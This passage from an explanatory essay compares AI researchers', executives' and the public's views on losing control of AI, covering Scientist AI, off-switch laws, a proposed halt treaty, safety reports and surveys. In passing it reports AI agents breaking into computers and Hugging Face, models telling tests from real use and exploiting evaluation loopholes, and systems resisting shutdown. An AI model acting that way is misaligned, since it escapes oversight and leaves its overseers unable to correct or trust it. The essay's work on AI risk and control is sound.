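Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, said in 2023 that he saw a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". Two years later he founded LawZero, a non-profit developing what he calls Scientist AI, which would predict and explain but have no goals of its own. People could also use it to check an agent. For example, before a manufacturer's invoice agent paid a bill, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the payment was harmful and block it if that chance exceeded a set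 limit.

Even a coffee-fetching machine has a reason to resist shutdown that a system with no goals would lack. But companies pay for agents because they can act. A system that checks an agent would also have to understand the agent's plans well enough to notice a clever deception. And someone could turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would achieve a goal. Bengio's design may be most useful as a check on other systems rather than as a replacement for them.

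Stuart Russell, who helped devise the off-switch game, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that the law should require companies to use an off-switch if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. Three years later, OpenAI's agents broke into other computers. Such a law would have left on-call staff no choice about shutting the agents down, but it could have worked only once OpenAI knew of the attack, more than a week after it began.

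Russell also thinks developers should have to show a system is safe before they release it, as the builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do. Critics can fairly reply that nobody knows how to prove this for a large neural network, so the rule would amount to a ban. Russell considers that a problem for the developers to solve. The requirement looks reasonable for systems that could escape control but would be excessive for a model that sorts invoices.

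On 13 October 2026 Bengio and Hinton joined about 400 scientists in signing an open letter that calls for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack and to record containment failures. Recording failures would be easy to start and would give later surveys and forecasts firmer evidence.

### Yudkowsky and Soares: nobody should build it

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, want governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, so the systems end up with drives that nobody chose. A superintelligence would use the world's resources to satisfy those drives, and people would die as a side effect. Because it could stop developers from correcting it, they would have to succeed on the first attempt.

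Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think an off-switch has to work before a superintelligence exists. Their proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have governments limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and restrict some AI research. MIRI argues that a halt needs all the relevant companies and governments to take part.

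Amodei's main reply is that Yudkowsky and Soares treat a theory about single-minded machines as a proof. Another reply is that developers get more than one attempt, because weaker models show the same faults first. Researchers have already found and fixed some of these faults in models too weak to do great harm. But a fix for today's models may fail in one that can hide its faults, and nobody can test that without building such a model. David Krueger, another AI researcher, told Democracy Now! that "we just don't know how to build it safely."

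A halt would also get harder to enforce over time. Suppose better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given capability every year. After ten years, a training run at the legal limit could produce a model that would have needed about a thousand times as much computing when the treaty began. MIRI's proposal restricts research for this reason, but inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can monitor research. MIRI's case for certainty is weak, but its argument that nobody has earned the right to try is much stronger and doesn't require certainty.

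### The critics of this framing

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that many AI chief executives and some of their harshest critics make the same mistake. Both assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, leaving only the choice of how fast to build it. The three researchers expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that how quickly people and organisations change will limit the effects. A new drug, for example, still has to go through clinical trials.

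They favour many defences, of which aligning models is only one, and call society's resilience "the most neglected component". They also doubt that AI is close to improving itself without people. Agents do well on tasks whose results are easy to check, but they are progressing much more slowly on open-ended tasks. When frontier agents wrote research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected them.

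That is useful evidence against Christiano's one-in-three estimate, since running a research programme is open-ended work. It is less reassuring about escape. The result of breaking into a computer is easy to check, and UK government testers found in December that OpenAI's newest models could take over a hardened simulated network unaided. Slow institutions may limit how fast AI transforms medicine, but an escaping system can do damage without waiting for organisations to adopt it. The agents in July entered Hugging Face without anyone there deciding to use them.

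Narayanan and Kapoor dealt more directly with control in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They recommended familiar methods such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and strict limits on access. Nadella's rules are similar, which suggests that people who disagree about superintelligence can agree on how to control ordinary AI agents, such as one that processes invoices.

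Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi go further in *AI as Social Technology*, also from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They trace the fear of machines with their own interests to 1990s science fiction and call its survival "a scandal". But an idea's origin does not determine whether it is true, and Turing had raised the prospect of machines surpassing people four decades earlier.

Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Hall that AI is a "web of interconnected technologies", so reducing the answer to a single switch or slowdown is "reductive". For example, if the invoice agent has already sent forged bank details to the agents that order parts and forecast cash, those two will go on using the false details after the clerk stops the invoice agent.

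The best reply to Baker's criticism is to accept the description and build more than one switch. Eran Kahana prefers the phrase "an ecosystem of actions" that can stop, isolate or safely degrade a system. Baker and Kahana both want better monitoring, which would let the manufacturer see which other agents had received the details. Baker's criticism is a good reason to distrust a law that only requires a switch, but it is no reason to leave any agent without one.

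### What the International AI Safety Report found

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, describes disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control is and does not take a side. Some experts consider the scenarios implausible, some consider them likely, and others think they deserve attention mainly because the harm would be so severe. The report found that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, including working for long periods without help. Models had also become better at telling tests from real use and at finding loopholes in evaluations, so developers might miss a dangerous capability before release.

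The 2025 edition reached the same main conclusion, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes that edition's finding of "broad consensus" that AI at the time could not pose this risk. The report is the best available statement of what scientists agree on, but its latest edition predates the attack on Hugging Face.

### What surveys of researchers show

In autumn 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those invited, answered a survey. The organisers gave randomly chosen groups different wordings. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the first question asked what probability respondents put on "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

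| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causing the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The third event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Mentioning control probably made people think of a specific danger they would otherwise have overlooked. The change in wording therefore made as much difference as the gap between a leader who says 5% and one who says 10%. The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers.

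Low response rates are another problem, because worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, or busy sceptics less likely. Self-selection can have a large effect. When organisers asked the audience at a public event at Harvard about AI risk a similar question, the average answer was 50.5%.

Researchers appear less alarmed when asked open-ended questions. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI, though a larger group mentioned the control or alignment of future systems. The two results are compatible, since a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about harms that are already happening.

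In a smaller survey, 78% of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. About a tenth of the 1,090 professionals invited took part. Only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to seek resources and avoid shutdown. Those who were least concerned tended to know the least about such ideas. This suggests that some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but people who already find the arguments convincing are also more likely to read about them.

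Researchers seem to have moved towards favouring slower AI development. In the 2023 survey, about 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while about 38% said faster progress would. Tech Brew (2025) reported another survey in which four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% favoured it. By November 2026, more than half of respondents to a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

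The questions differed, so the three results don't measure a trend exactly. The newest figure also groups people who agree with Amodei with people who agree with Yudkowsky. The smaller survey had a better question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reproduces the question's four options, which separate "We should never build AGI" from "Eventually, but not soon".

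Security officials share some of the concern. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers, and most expected AI systems close to AGI within a few years. Dozens of current and former officials saw at least a 10% chance that humans would lose control of AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*).

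### Company staff and the public

Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026, compared the company's staff with US adults. In August, 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. These answers about capability don't show how likely either group thinks loss of control is, or whether Anthropic's staff would support a pause. The July letter and Evan Hubinger's public estimate of more than 10% are better evidence of concern inside the company, but neither comes from a representative sample.

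In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). That goal is easy to support when a question mentions no drawbacks. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, which is nearer to Amodei's position than to Yudkowsky's.

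Loss of control may not be the main reason people support an AI slowdown. Anthropic (2026) reported that among nearly 52,000 Americans polled in late 2025, the most common fear was losing jobs, at 64%. A slowdown that kept AI under control but still let it replace workers might disappoint many of the people who now support one.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the businessman Richard Branson, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 people have since added their names. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Musk and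 Zuckerberg did not sign.

The statement's proposed ban is less restrictive than the 2023 letter's proposal in that companies could keep building more capable AI short of superintelligence, but more restrictive in that it has no end date. Neither condition for lifting the ban is close to being met. The international report shows that scientists disagree even about how likely loss of control is, and the polls show that the public wants slower development.

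The statement's weak point is the word "consensus". It does not specify who would measure consensus or how many dissenters would block it, and LeCun and Yudkowsky may never agree about superintelligence. Defenders of the statement can reply that medicine handles the same difficulty by having regulators decide when the evidence for a drug is good enough, though someone would first have to create such a regulator for AI.

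Altman came close to accepting the first condition in November 2026, when he and Greg Brockman put human control ahead of building superintelligence at all. But the statement would stop work until scientists agreed that it was safe, while OpenAI continues working unless it concludes that the danger is too great.

### Three points of comparison

| Point | Researchers | Executives |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the risk | A median of 5% or 10% in 2023, depending on the wording. Hinton says 10–20%, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence. | Amodei said 25% for things going very badly from any cause, and Musk says 10–20%. Huang and Andreessen dismiss the danger. |
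| Trust in off-switches | Russell wants a compulsory one. Hinton expects it to fail in the long run, and Baker rejects the idea of a single switch. | Nadella and Clark propose them and Salesforce sells one. Gates thinks a switch is not enough. |
| Willingness to halt | Christiano wants a pause now. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty. | Amodei rejects a general pause and has delayed his own next models. None of the five company heads named above signed the prohibition. |

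The executives who fear AI most rate the risk at least as high as the typical researcher does, so their estimates can't explain why they are less willing to halt. Their jobs explain part of it. A researcher can call for a pause without losing customers or dismissing staff, and a chief executive who wanted to stop for good would probably leave or never take the post. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers. But the executives also argue that whoever stops first loses any influence over those who continue, and researchers have to answer that. Christiano and Yudkowsky both take the argument seriously. Christiano wants companies to secure their secrets before they need to stop, and Yudkowsky wants a treaty that stops everyone at once.
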